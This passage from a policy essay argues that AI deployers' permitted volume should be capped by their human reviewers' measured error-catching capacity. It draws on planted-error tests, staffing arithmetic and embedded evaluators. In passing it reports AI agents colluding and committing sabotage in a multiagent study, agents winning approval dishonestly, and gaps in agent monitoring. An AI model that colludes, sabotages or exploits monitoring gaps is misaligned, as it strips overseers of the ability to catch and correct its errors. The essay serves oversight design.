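| Errors flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 495 | 495 |
| Reviewers needed | 8 | 8 |
| Errors people catch | 72 | 36 |
| Errors that get through | 28 | 64 |

Either checker reduces the staff from 137 people to eight, so companies will want one. With either, the reviewers read slightly over 500 cases a day and catch 90% of the errors among them. If the company planted its test errors in the reviewers' queue, after the checker, it would measure a detection rate of 90% in both cases. It has to plant them in the agents' output, before the checker, to discover the real rate, which is 72% with one checker and 36% with the other. The planted errors must also include the kinds the checker tends to miss, which are the hardest to think of.

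Checking a random sample of unflagged outputs would help with that. Nine more reviewers could check about 660 a day. They would find roughly one error a day if the company had the first checker and four if it had the second, so the company would probably know which one it had within about a week. This would raise the number of reviewers from 8 to 17, still far fewer than 137.

Using a checker from a different developer should reduce the overlap, though it may not remove it, since developers train on much of the same text. It also seems wise to stop the checker and the agent from exchanging messages. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of Claude agents colluded, committed sabotage and had ordinary coordination failures. Anthropic acknowledges that it knows very little about how agents behave together in complicated real settings. Until more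 is known, a company should count an AI checker towards its oversight capacity only to the extent that the checker and the people behind it have passed a test together.

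## What the cases show about the argument for a capacity condition

The cases differ in who measured the oversight, and in whether a shortage of overseers reduced the activity they were overseeing.

| Case | Measure of oversight | Who checked it | What happened when capacity fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Share of profiles that counsellors changed | Labour ministry | Counsellors rushed and accepted nearly every profile |
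| Spanish domestic violence scores | Share of scores that police kept | Officials and outside researchers | No rule limited the use of the scores |
| Allegheny County hotline | Response to accidentally wrong scores | Researchers, afterwards | No known shortage |
| Chinese robotaxis | Cars per remote officer | City governments | The ratio caps the fleet, at least on paper |
| Waymo in San Francisco | Staffing and response times | Waymo itself | Cars blocked streets until Waymo paused its service |
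| NuScale's reactors | Crew performance in a simulator | Nuclear regulator | A plant may not run with fewer operators than its approved minimum |
| US air traffic | Facilities short of controllers | The FAA, which employs them | The FAA cut flights |
| Airport baggage screening | Planted threats that each screener caught | Employers, under public rules | Weak screeners retrain before they return |
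| Coding agents | Hidden defects that people fixed | Researchers | Nothing slowed the agents down |

In the nuclear, air traffic and baggage cases, someone with authority reduces the activity or takes a person off the job when oversight falls short. In Poland and San Francisco no rule required anyone to slow down.

These cases show that regulators can run such rules, but not how much harm the rules prevent, because none compares similar workplaces with and without such a rule. The industries with the strictest rules also have unusually powerful regulators and decades of practice at the same few tasks.

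### The argument in four premises

1. Some uses of AI are acceptable only if someone catches enough of the system's errors in time.
2. How many errors people catch depends on those people and their working conditions as well as on the model.
3. Deployers in the same risk tier differ in how well their overseers can do this.
4. Regulators can measure the difference well enough to act on it.

If the first three claims are true, a rule based only on the tier will allow some deployers to run a system under conditions that make its use unacceptable. The fourth makes it practical to address this problem.

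### Which uses depend on catching errors

Lawmakers already treat many uses this way. The AI Act requires oversight of hiring software because a wrong ranking can keep someone from getting a job, and applicants rarely learn enough to correct the mistake themselves.

Many other uses don't depend on a reviewer. If an agent suggests a bad title for a slide, the user deletes it. The nuclear regulator could accept limited evidence about NuScale's crew because the reactors would cool themselves for 72 hours. At the other extreme, Green would prohibit police facial recognition even if reviewers caught every false match. The argument applies only to uses between these extremes, where uncaught errors cause harm but the use is acceptable if most errors are caught.

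### What the overseers contribute

The best evidence comes from experiments that keep the machine the same and change the conditions. Anthropic's Claude Code can ask the user for permission before it runs a command, which was the default until the company began replacing the prompts with an automated check in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the company hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

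How a system helps people also matters. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which systems that gave direct answers made people rely on them more over time. When the systems later gave wrong advice, those people were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

It is harder to predict which working methods will help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's answer. But *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy researchers steadily lowered from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%, and only one in eight volunteered that the AI had got worse. In the final stage, those who had formed their own view first scored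 52%, against 65% for the others. This was a laboratory task with an unusually abrupt failure, and 38% of the physicians were still in training. Still, a regulator should be wary of accepting a method as proof of good oversight without measuring the result.

### Differences between deployers

This premise has the least direct evidence. No study seems to have given the same model to several deployers in one risk tier and compared their detection rates. The indirect evidence is that robotaxi operators have very different numbers of cars per remote worker, and that advanced programmers fixed hidden defects over three times as often as beginners, though both groups were tiny.

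Official documents would not show many of the differences. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a standard way for financial firms to document what their agents may do. It notes that if people approve an agent's actions as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its documents state. Only the deployment's own approval logs can help distinguish real approval from reflex, so a developer's certificate can't establish which is happening.

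Staffing must vary between deployers, since they choose it themselves, but the case for a capacity condition depends on how much their detection rates vary. If nearly every lender caught between 80% and 85% of errors at its normal volume, one rule for the whole tier would work about as well with much less paperwork. Regulators could measure the variation by collecting planted-error results before they impose any limits.

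### Whether the measurements are good enough

Airport screening shows that planted errors can identify weak reviewers, although reviewers' scores on these tests overstate how many real threats they catch. The method needs cases with a known right answer. Nobody could have confidently planted a wrong profile in a Polish job centre, because the ministry never established which profiles were right.

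Reid and colleagues suggest a partial solution for cases from past work. Experts review the cases with as much time as they need, and the organisation then compares the results with what reviewers catch under their normal load. This works if careful people can agree on the answer, but it won't reveal errors that everyone misses.

The volume of work also varies more than an average shows. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) tested a policy for deciding which transactions need human review. On one dataset, the policy sent an average of 46% of cases to people, but in at least one period in 20 it sent all of them. A team able to review half the cases would have been too small in 41% of periods.

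A deployer can also have oversight capacity but not use it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that cost or negligence may lead an organisation to forgo oversight. Scores also go out of date because reviewers' skills fade. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares reviewers to pilots, who must regularly fly without the autopilot, and argues that oversight rules should require a demonstrated ability to override the system.

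The measurements seem good enough for frequent, similar decisions where experts can establish the right answer, such as refunds, insurance claims and many loan applications. They are poor for rare decisions and for disasters nobody has imagined. Tests that use only accidental errors also don't show that reviewers would resist an agent that tries to win approval dishonestly.

### Other safeguards may work better

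In Britain, the Locomotives Act of 1865 required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of a self-propelled vehicle. In *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer thinks that human review of every AI decision repeats the mistake of holding a machine to a human's pace. Palmer thinks testing before launch, live monitoring and circuit breakers that stop a misbehaving system would control the risk better and let the software run at full speed.

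Anthropic's experiment strongly supports this view. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and the testers caught only six that it missed. Having people read every prompt as well would have raised the total only to 943. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers may have been less careful with somebody else's code than they would be with their own, but these limitations are unlikely to explain the whole gap of 75 percentage points between the check and the testers.

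The objection is right, then, about routine permission prompts, but a capacity condition that measured detection would lead to the same conclusion. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of dangerous commands can't support much autonomy, so the deployer would have to use a better safeguard. It would be perverse for the condition to make the deployer hire more people to click "approve" instead.

Automatic limits can also be worse than human review. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who approved an agent's actions during the task with people who also wrote permission rules for it. In the first 94 valid submissions, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach. Only 16 people in that sample had written rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a deployer needs to test its automatic limits too.

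Neither Anthropic nor Palmer wants to remove people completely. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Palmer would keep human review for the small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual, where a reviewer can listen to that individual and change the outcome. Someone still has to decide how many of these cases one reviewer can handle. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts, which gives some reason for optimism about such work. They are at least reading the plans, though a rejection rate doesn't show that they reject the right ones.

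### When nobody can oversee the system

If no reviewer can reach the required detection rate, a capacity condition would set the permitted volume at zero. Critics could fairly call this a ban that no legislature voted for.

Sometimes a ban is the right result. If a use is acceptable only when someone catches the errors, and nobody can, it isn't acceptable yet. Mitchell and colleagues observe that people rarely question whether appropriate oversight of a given system is possible. A capacity condition would force a deployer to find out whether it is before launch.

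Instead of giving up, the deployer could also let the agent draft payments without sending them, restrict it to the cases that reviewers judge well, or delay its actions so that people can reverse them. Each option reduces what reviewers have to catch.

However, waiting can do serious harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that society might accept a diagnostic AI that is slightly less accurate than the average specialist if specialists are scarce and it greatly shortens the wait. A patient who would otherwise see nobody for nine months gains little from a rule requiring a second opinion if no doctor is available to give one. Lawmakers should then exempt the use and say openly that they accept the unreviewed errors. This would be more honest than requiring a reviewer and ignoring whether the reviewer can do the job.

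### The advantage of large firms

Suppose a regulator asks reviewers to catch 29 out of 29 planted errors, and deployers plant errors in 3% of the decisions under review. The lender with 1,200 reviews a day would finish the test in one day, while a small lender with 20 decisions a week would need almost a year. Absences also hurt small teams more, because one sick reviewer removes half the capacity of a team of two but only 6% of the capacity of a team of 17.

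Required capacity grows with volume, so the small lender doesn't need 17 reviewers. It still needs separate test sessions, which a trade association could run for many firms at once. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* similarly suggests that shared benchmarks for testing the agents themselves could help banks that can't afford their own evaluations. But a shared test is less like the bank's real work.

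This reduces the disadvantage but doesn't remove it. Even if regulators spare most small deployers the full test, they shouldn't exempt a small clinic whose AI prescribes dangerous drugs, because an overdose harms a patient as much there as in a large hospital.

### When the machine is more accurate than the reviewer

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers catch 90 of the errors, but they also reject 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions, which is 198. Review therefore raises the number of wrong outcomes from 100 to 208 (10 missed errors plus 198 wrongly rejected decisions) and makes the decisions take longer.

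The research suggests this is a real possibility. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises an analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. The pair beat either one alone when the person was better than the AI, but did about half a standard deviation worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that simply combining human and AI judgments improved accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect way of choosing between them could have added at most 8.9 percentage points.

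Total accuracy isn't always the right measure, though. In the example, review prevents 90 missed errors but causes 198 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a missed error does more than 2.2 times as much harm as a false alarm. Wrongly approving a dangerous prescription might do a hundred times as much harm as making a patient wait for a second check. With film recommendations, the two kinds of mistake do about equal harm, so review would not be worthwhile.

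The objection therefore requires a change to the condition. A regulator should compare the harm caused by the AI with reviewers to the harm caused by the AI alone, counting false alarms in both cases. If the AI alone causes less harm, a lack of reviewers is no reason to limit its autonomy, and the regulator then only needs to decide whether its error rate is low enough for the risk tier.

### Autonomy earned by the AI's record

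The main rival principle is to relax approval requirements as an AI proves reliable. The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls this graduated autonomy. People still make decisions under this approach, at points that depend on how risky and reversible an action is.

*Soei* (2026) proposes a detailed version for coding agents. It has five levels, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent moves up when it meets preset standards on test tasks and moves down automatically if its results get worse, for instance after a model upgrade.

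This is enough where errors become apparent without review. If an agent sorts parcels, the missorted ones come back and the company can count them. Loan refusals are different, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

When errors are hard to notice without checking, the AI's record depends on the people who check it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a practitioner's rule that an agent can take a type of action without approval once people accept about 95% of its proposals unchanged, unless the action is irreversible. Nobody has measured whether 95% is the right threshold. Claude Code users already approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. An agent could gain autonomy under this rule simply because its users were tired. Anyone relying on approvals as evidence about the AI first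 needs to know what share of errors the approvers catch.

Graduated autonomy also requires spare reviewers in case an agent loses autonomy. Suppose an agent makes 12,000 decisions a day and has performed well enough that only 10% of them are reviewed, which takes 17 people at four minutes per decision. If a bad update means every decision must be reviewed again, that would take 164 people. Without the extra reviewers, the company has to be able to cut the agent's output by 90% at once, or it will be tempted to overlook the bad results. Automatic demotion can also fail. In a stress test, the policy in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* should have returned every case to people after the data changed, but it kept 99% of them automated.

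### Liability for powerless reviewers

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin would rely more on courts. A deployer would be negligent if it gave someone a "warm body" role, with no real influence over the system, and harm followed. Deployers would have to design the work around human abilities and train reviewers on how the system fails. Developers would have to show that they had followed recognised safety standards. Both deployers and developers would have to monitor the system and report failures.

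One aim of a capacity condition is to stop the reviewer from becoming a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for a badly designed system. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

Htin prefers negligence to strict liability, which would make companies pay even if they had been careful. Htin worries that strict liability would discourage innovation and open-source development, and that it suits fixed products better than software that changes after release.

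The proposal uses a formula from American law under which someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. For example, a lender could have hired two more reviewers for €120,000 a year. If they would have removed a 10% annual chance of a €2 million loss, the expected saving is €200,000 a year and the lender should have hired them. A court can only do this calculation if it knows how much the two reviewers would have reduced the risk, and measured oversight capacity would provide that number.

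Liability may be enough where victims can recognise the harm, trace it and recover their money from a solvent company. A business customer will probably notice and complain if an AI agent overcharges it, but a rejected job applicant may never suspect the software, so the employer has little reason to fear a lawsuit. Liability is also a weaker deterrent for large harms, because a company's assets limit what it can be made to pay. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) draws on earlier economic research to show this. Bauer runs a compliance firm, but this point doesn't depend on that. A company with €1 million in assets has much the same financial reason to prevent a €50 million disaster as a €1 million one.

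The law is also incomplete. Bauer notes that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules under a new Product Liability Directive, which makes it easier to prove a defect in a complicated product. The directive should help someone suing over faulty software more than someone suing a bank that had too few reviewers.

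Financial regulators seem to be moving towards accountability for the whole organisation. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, suggested such accountability matters more than having a person in the loop. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, give a good reason for this shift. When decisions arrive faster than anyone can understand them, the person who approves them has the authority but not the knowledge to be responsible. Their argument is theoretical, but it fits the 29 seconds per case at the understaffed lender. They suggest making someone responsible for whole batches of decisions or for the system itself.

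That owner could be accountable for the deployer's oversight capacity. Courts act after harm occurs, sometimes years later, but a capacity condition can limit the system as soon as oversight capacity falls, for example on the day two reviewers resign.

### Uses too fast for any reviewer

For some systems, the number of overseers a deployer has makes no difference. A car at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres in two seconds, so an emergency braking system can't wait for a person to notice the danger and respond. The same is true of equipment that cuts power to protect an electricity grid, and of software that blocks a cyberattack within milliseconds. The risk tier alone should determine whether these systems may run, and what testing, limits and automatic shutdown they need.

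People still set the limits beforehand and investigate failures afterwards. They may also decide when to restart a system that has shut itself down, so their capacity matters again if many systems stop at once.

A single product can involve both kinds of decision. A robotaxi has to brake by itself, but it can ask a person whether to cross a junction with no working lights, as long as it waits somewhere safe. Regulators would therefore have to classify individual actions as well as products.

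They should also check whether the speed is necessary. Many payments can wait, unlike braking. A company that sends transfers instantly could hold large ones for an hour at little cost, even if it argues that no reviewer could keep up. If a short delay would give people time to catch serious errors, a deployer that chooses a speed too fast for oversight should still have to meet the capacity condition.

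## How a capacity condition could be written and checked

Under a capacity condition, a deployer may run its AI system up to the lower of two limits, one set by the risk tier and the other by what its reviewers have shown they can handle. This rule is easy to state, but its terms are harder to define because a company that wants more volume can often get it more cheaply by changing the numbers than by hiring people.

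### The lower of two limits

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay refunds, change orders and write to customers. It has eight reviewers with 294 usable minutes each, and a review takes four minutes, so they can handle 588 reviews a day. If one action in five needs review, they can support 2,940 actions a day:

capacity limit = reviews the team can do per day ÷ share of actions that need review

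If the risk tier allows only 2,000 actions a day, hiring more reviewers won't raise that limit. If the tier allows 10,000, the company may run 2,940 until it hires more reviewers, and with 28 it could run the full 10,000. Current tiers mostly restrict what a system may do and seldom set daily numbers, so in practice the tier would usually limit the kinds of action the agent may take, and the reviewers' capacity would limit how many.

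Some harmful actions get through even below the limit. If 1% of the reviewed actions are harmful, there are about 5.9 a day, and reviewers who catch 80% of them miss about 1.2. If these are mistaken refunds of €20, the misses cost less than another reviewer would, but if they are wrong drug doses, 1.2 a day is far too many. So the regulator has to set the minimum detection rate separately for each kind of use.

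The reviewers never see the other 2,352 actions. If 0.1% of those are harmful, that adds 2.4 harmful actions a day, twice as many as the reviewers miss among the actions they do see.

A limit of 588 reviews also leaves no spare time for peaks. If the rule let the company plan for reviewers to be busy only 80% of the time, the limit would fall to 470 reviews and about 2,350 actions. The limit should also apply by the hour, like the flight cap at Newark.

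### Which actions go to review

The easiest way to raise the limit is to send a smaller share of actions to reviewers. If the company sends one in ten instead of one in five, the same eight people appear to support 5,880 actions a day. An inspector who looked only at the reviewers would find nothing wrong, because their number, turnaround and detection rate are unchanged.

| | One in five reviewed | One in ten reviewed |
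|---|---|---|
| Actions allowed per day | 2,940 | 5,880 |
| Actions of the kinds that originally needed review | 588 | 1,176 |
| Harmful actions among them | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| Actions reviewed | 588 | 588 |
| Harmful actions caught | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Harmful actions that get through | 1.2 | 7.1 |

When the volume doubles, the missed harm rises sixfold. The table assumes that the company stops reviewing a random half of the risky actions. If it chose better, so that the half it still reviewed contained 80% of the harmful actions, about 4.2 harmful actions would get through, still far more than before.

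The permission therefore has to fix which actions go to a person. It could list them by type, for example every refund above €200, every deletion of a customer's data and every message that refuses a claim. The company could also send a person other actions that the agent is unsure about, but a confidence cut-off shouldn't replace the list, because the company can change a cut-off in seconds.

The company has little reason to improve its agent unless doing so lets it shorten the list. It could justify removing a type of action by having experts re-examine a random sample of that type. Finding no harmful actions in a sample of about 3,000 would support a claim that the harm rate is below 0.1%. At four minutes per action, the review would take the whole team about a week. That is a lot of time, but the company would recover it quickly if the agent really had become that reliable.

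Companies could also exploit the definition of an action. A company's agent could split a €1,000 refund into five refunds of €200 to stay under the threshold, or put 50 refunds on one screen for a reviewer to approve with a single click. The rule should require adding up payments to the same customer and counting the 50 refunds as 50 reviews.

Halving the time per review to two minutes would also double the limit. But if the detection rate fell to 60% at that pace, about 4.7 harmful actions a day would get through. So only reviews done at the same pace as in the test the team passed should count towards the limit.

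Finally, the permission has to state what happens when nobody answers in time. If the agent may proceed after 30 minutes without an answer, any backlog longer than that lets it act without review. The safe default for a refund is to wait, but waiting is dangerous when a bank card may have been stolen, so in that case the agent should block the card and let a person unblock it later.

### Ways to verify capacity

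No single method covers staffing, speed and accuracy.

| Method | What it can prove | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing returns | How many trained reviewers the company says it has on duty | A few hours of paperwork | Whether they check anything |
| System logs | Time per review, turnaround and length of the queue | Software that records each step | Errors nobody noticed |
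| Planted-error tests | Detection rate and false alarms in normal work | Realistic cases and extra reviews | Kinds of error nobody planted |
| Surge drills | Whether the limits hold on a very busy day | Part of a day of the team's time | Emergencies unlike the drill |
| Reviewer examinations | Whether a person can recognise errors under good conditions | A few hours per reviewer | Fatigue and pressure |
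| Resident examiners | Whether daily practice matches the documents | Several skilled salaries per company | Whatever the company keeps from them |
| Public reporting | Trends and differences between companies | Little work, but some loss of secrecy | Anything the company leaves out |

For most deployers, logs and planted errors would provide most of the evidence. Planting errors in 3% of reviews would take about 70 minutes a day of the eight reviewers' combined time and lower the limit from 2,940 actions to about 2,850. To stop a company from choosing easy errors, the regulator could supply some of them and pick the days when the software inserts them. The number of planted errors needed depends on the required detection rate (see the airport section).

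A staffing return is weak evidence on its own but useful when compared with the logs. Suppose the company reports eight reviewers, but the logs contain 588 decisions from only five accounts. Five people would have about two and a half minutes for each case, compared with four minutes for eight people. The inspector can then ask whether three reviewers were absent or reviewers were sharing accounts.

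In a surge drill, the inspector deliberately sends the team more work than it can handle, such as 900 cases for eight reviewers who can properly review 588. The best result is that the team leaves some cases unreviewed, the agent slows down, and none of the waiting payments go out. If the team clears all 900, it has spent an average of about two minutes and 37 seconds on each case, and the inspector should look closely at how many planted errors the team missed. Companies are likely to make the mistake of praising a team that finishes.

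Exams are most useful for new reviewers, who shouldn't count towards capacity until they pass. A regulator learns much less from exams about how a whole team works together, which is why NuScale had to put its complete crews through simulator trials.

A small shop whose agent sends refunds could reasonably submit only a staffing return and its logs. A large lender should add tests with planted errors and an annual drill. Resident examiners make sense only for the few companies where a failure could do enormous damage. Placing six examiners at each of 5,000 deployers would take 30,000 people, all of whom would still need to be trained.

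### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two AI developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. The terms of these arrangements show what a resident examiner would need, although the evaluators mostly study models and safeguards and don't measure how many errors a deployer's reviewers catch.

Anthropic's arrangement gives more access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The company had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have desks, company equipment and access similar to that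 of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in each category.

METR had less freedom in an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, but readers had to trust that it had behaved well.

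Better access can add to a review, as one published in November shows. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR received a private version of the report and other internal data from Anthropic, and it could disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether that affected the findings. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

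The same report also shows a weakness of public reporting. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two and it thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. Similarly, a deployer close to its limit whose reviewers caught 41 of 50 planted errors could truthfully report a detection rate "above 80%", although the true rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. A capacity condition should require companies to publish the number of tests and misses, so that readers can see how uncertain the rate is.

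OpenAI's evaluators work under tighter limits. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access. In November, OpenAI announced four "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, the research groups Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't keep Altman's promise.

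Transluce agrees that its access isn't employee-like. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, which helps its independence, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management sees them, but no public authority does.

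Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes the pilot's terms on publication. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

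That last restriction would be the most damaging for checking oversight capacity. A reviewer's admission that the team clicks "approve" without reading on Friday afternoons is better evidence than a month of staffing reports. Under Apollo's terms, the company could refuse to confirm this, and the examiner would have to prove it from the logs.

Assessors' informal contact with employees is also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if Apollo is contacted by an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, which would be an obvious place to look for reviewers' complaints about a backlog. OpenAI replied that assessors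 can ask to talk to more employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but not for an overloaded review team, because publicity doesn't make the overload worse. The regulator should hear about an overload the same day and lower the company's limit while the company hires reviewers.

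Deep access can turn up problems. For example, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. An examiner who tests only the model would miss those risks.

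But none of these evaluators can make a company reduce its AI activity. Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise, but those examiners have a regulator's backing and METR doesn't. A month before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The November review suggests that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, so the objection about independence now looks somewhat too strong. The objection about authority still holds. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Giving evaluators the power to lower the company's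 limits would be a valuable addition.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because evaluators have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. A refund team is easier to test because the examiner knows which refunds are wrong. An examiner at an AI developer could start with tests that have known answers, such as whether staff notice a planted dangerous command, and acknowledge that whether the AI might try to undermine human control remains an open question.

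### When the model or the staff change

A test result describes particular people checking one model's errors, and either can change overnight.

Staff losses are easier to handle automatically, because the approval software records which qualified reviewers are logged in and can recalculate the limit. If two of the eight resign, the other six can handle 441 reviews and the limit drops to 2,205 actions that day. The regulator then only has to check that the software enforces the limit and that managers can't switch it off. It doesn't need to see the rota or rely on the company to report absences.

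The calculation assumes that the people who left were average. If the two best reviewers caught 95% of errors and the other six caught 75%, the team average would be 80%. Once the best two left, the average would fall to 75%, which is below the required rate no matter how few cases the team gets. The rule could require a new test whenever a quarter of the tested reviewers have left.

After a model update, the reviewers may be just as skilled but face unfamiliar errors. The company could have people review half of all actions until it has new test results. Its eight reviewers would then support 1,176 actions a day instead of 2,940. If the required detection rate is 80%, it would be enough for reviewers to miss at most five of 50 planted errors. If planted errors made up 3% of reviews, the test would take about three working days. Learning what kinds of mistakes the new model makes could take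 longer.

Developers sometimes change a model every few weeks, so fully retesting reviewers after each update would be excessive. A deployer could instead run the old and new versions on several hundred past cases and retest its reviewers only if the answers differ noticeably. Deployers can make this comparison only if they know about the change, and many use a model that runs on the developer's computers. The developer should therefore have to announce updates in advance and keep the old version available while deployers compare the two.

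A lower limit should take effect without a hearing when reviewers are absent, cases wait longer than the permitted turnaround or the team fails a test. The Gradient Institute's load thresholds work much like this, but the company can change them. California can already order a company to shrink its robotaxi fleet, but officials must decide to do so each time. With a written trigger, they wouldn't have to argue over the decision during an emergency.

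Lower limits can delay benefit payments and other decisions, so the permission should require a plan for the cases the system is no longer allowed to decide, such as having staff decide the urgent ones. The company also needs a way to challenge a failed test, since a good team will sometimes fail by chance.

How the company regains its higher limit depends on why the team failed. If its reviewers missed too many errors at four minutes a case but pass at six, the company could run 1,960 actions a day at the slower pace. If it retrains them and wants to return to four minutes, it should be allowed to test them on past cases whose outcomes no longer matter, at the full load of 2,940 a day, and raise the live limit after they pass. Passing at 1,960 wouldn't justify a return to 2,940, because it shows little about how the team copes with more work.

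### The growth cap on Wells Fargo

American bank supervisors have already held a company at its existing size until it showed that its controls worked. On 2 February 2018, the Federal Reserve (2018) restricted the growth of Wells Fargo after what it called widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns. The bank's assets could not exceed $1.95 trillion until it improved its governance and risk management, according to Orrick's *Federal Reserve blocks national bank's growth* (2018).

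The Federal Reserve's reasoning resembled the argument for a capacity condition. MinterEllison's *Wells Fargo to halt growth over governance issues* explains that Wells Fargo had pursued growth without managing all its main risks, and that serious problems were not reaching its board. The bank could continue its existing activities, so customers kept their accounts, but it couldn't grow while its controls were inadequate.

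The bank had to submit plans, have outsiders review both the plans and the resulting improvements, and report on its progress. The restriction lasted more than seven years, until the Federal Reserve removed it in June 2025 after a third-party review and its own review (Federal Reserve, *Wells Fargo is no longer subject to the asset growth restriction*, 2025). The rest of the 2018 order stayed in force (*FRB Lifts Asset Growth Restrictions on Wells Fargo following Management Reforms*). The Federal Reserve ended the order in March 2026, after a second outside review and after the bank had demonstrated that the improved programme was effective (Federal Reserve, 2026).

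Ending the order in two steps is worth copying. A deployer that has regained its old volume could stay under closer supervision for some months, since reviewers may perform unusually well while they know the limit depends on their performance. regreport.info's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited management, the board and strict supervision for the recovery and warned that all three would have to continue.

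The case doesn't show that a growth cap makes a company improve faster than fines or new managers would. Wells Fargo also agreed to replace four board members in 2018, and nobody can separate the effects. The cap was a response to past harm, while a capacity condition should apply from the first day.

Another difference is that the cap froze the bank near its existing size, and nobody had calculated how many assets its controls could support. For an AI deployer, freezing the volume may be too weak. At the lender with two reviewers, it would leave most cases unreviewed, so the limit has to be able to fall below the current volume.

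A cap also restricts only the quantity being measured. A bank with a limit on its assets can still expand businesses that need few assets, such as giving advice for a fee. An AI company with a limit on the number of actions could make each action larger, which is another reason to control the size of payments as well as their number.

The biggest mismatch with the Wells Fargo case is the timescale. Seven years is far too slow for an AI deployer, which needs a decision within days or weeks. A deployer also needs published pass marks, whereas Wells Fargo had to improve "sufficiently" in its supervisor's judgment. Vague standards are easier to defend when the supervisor knows the company well from having had staff inside it for years.

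### US bills and the Manchester Compact

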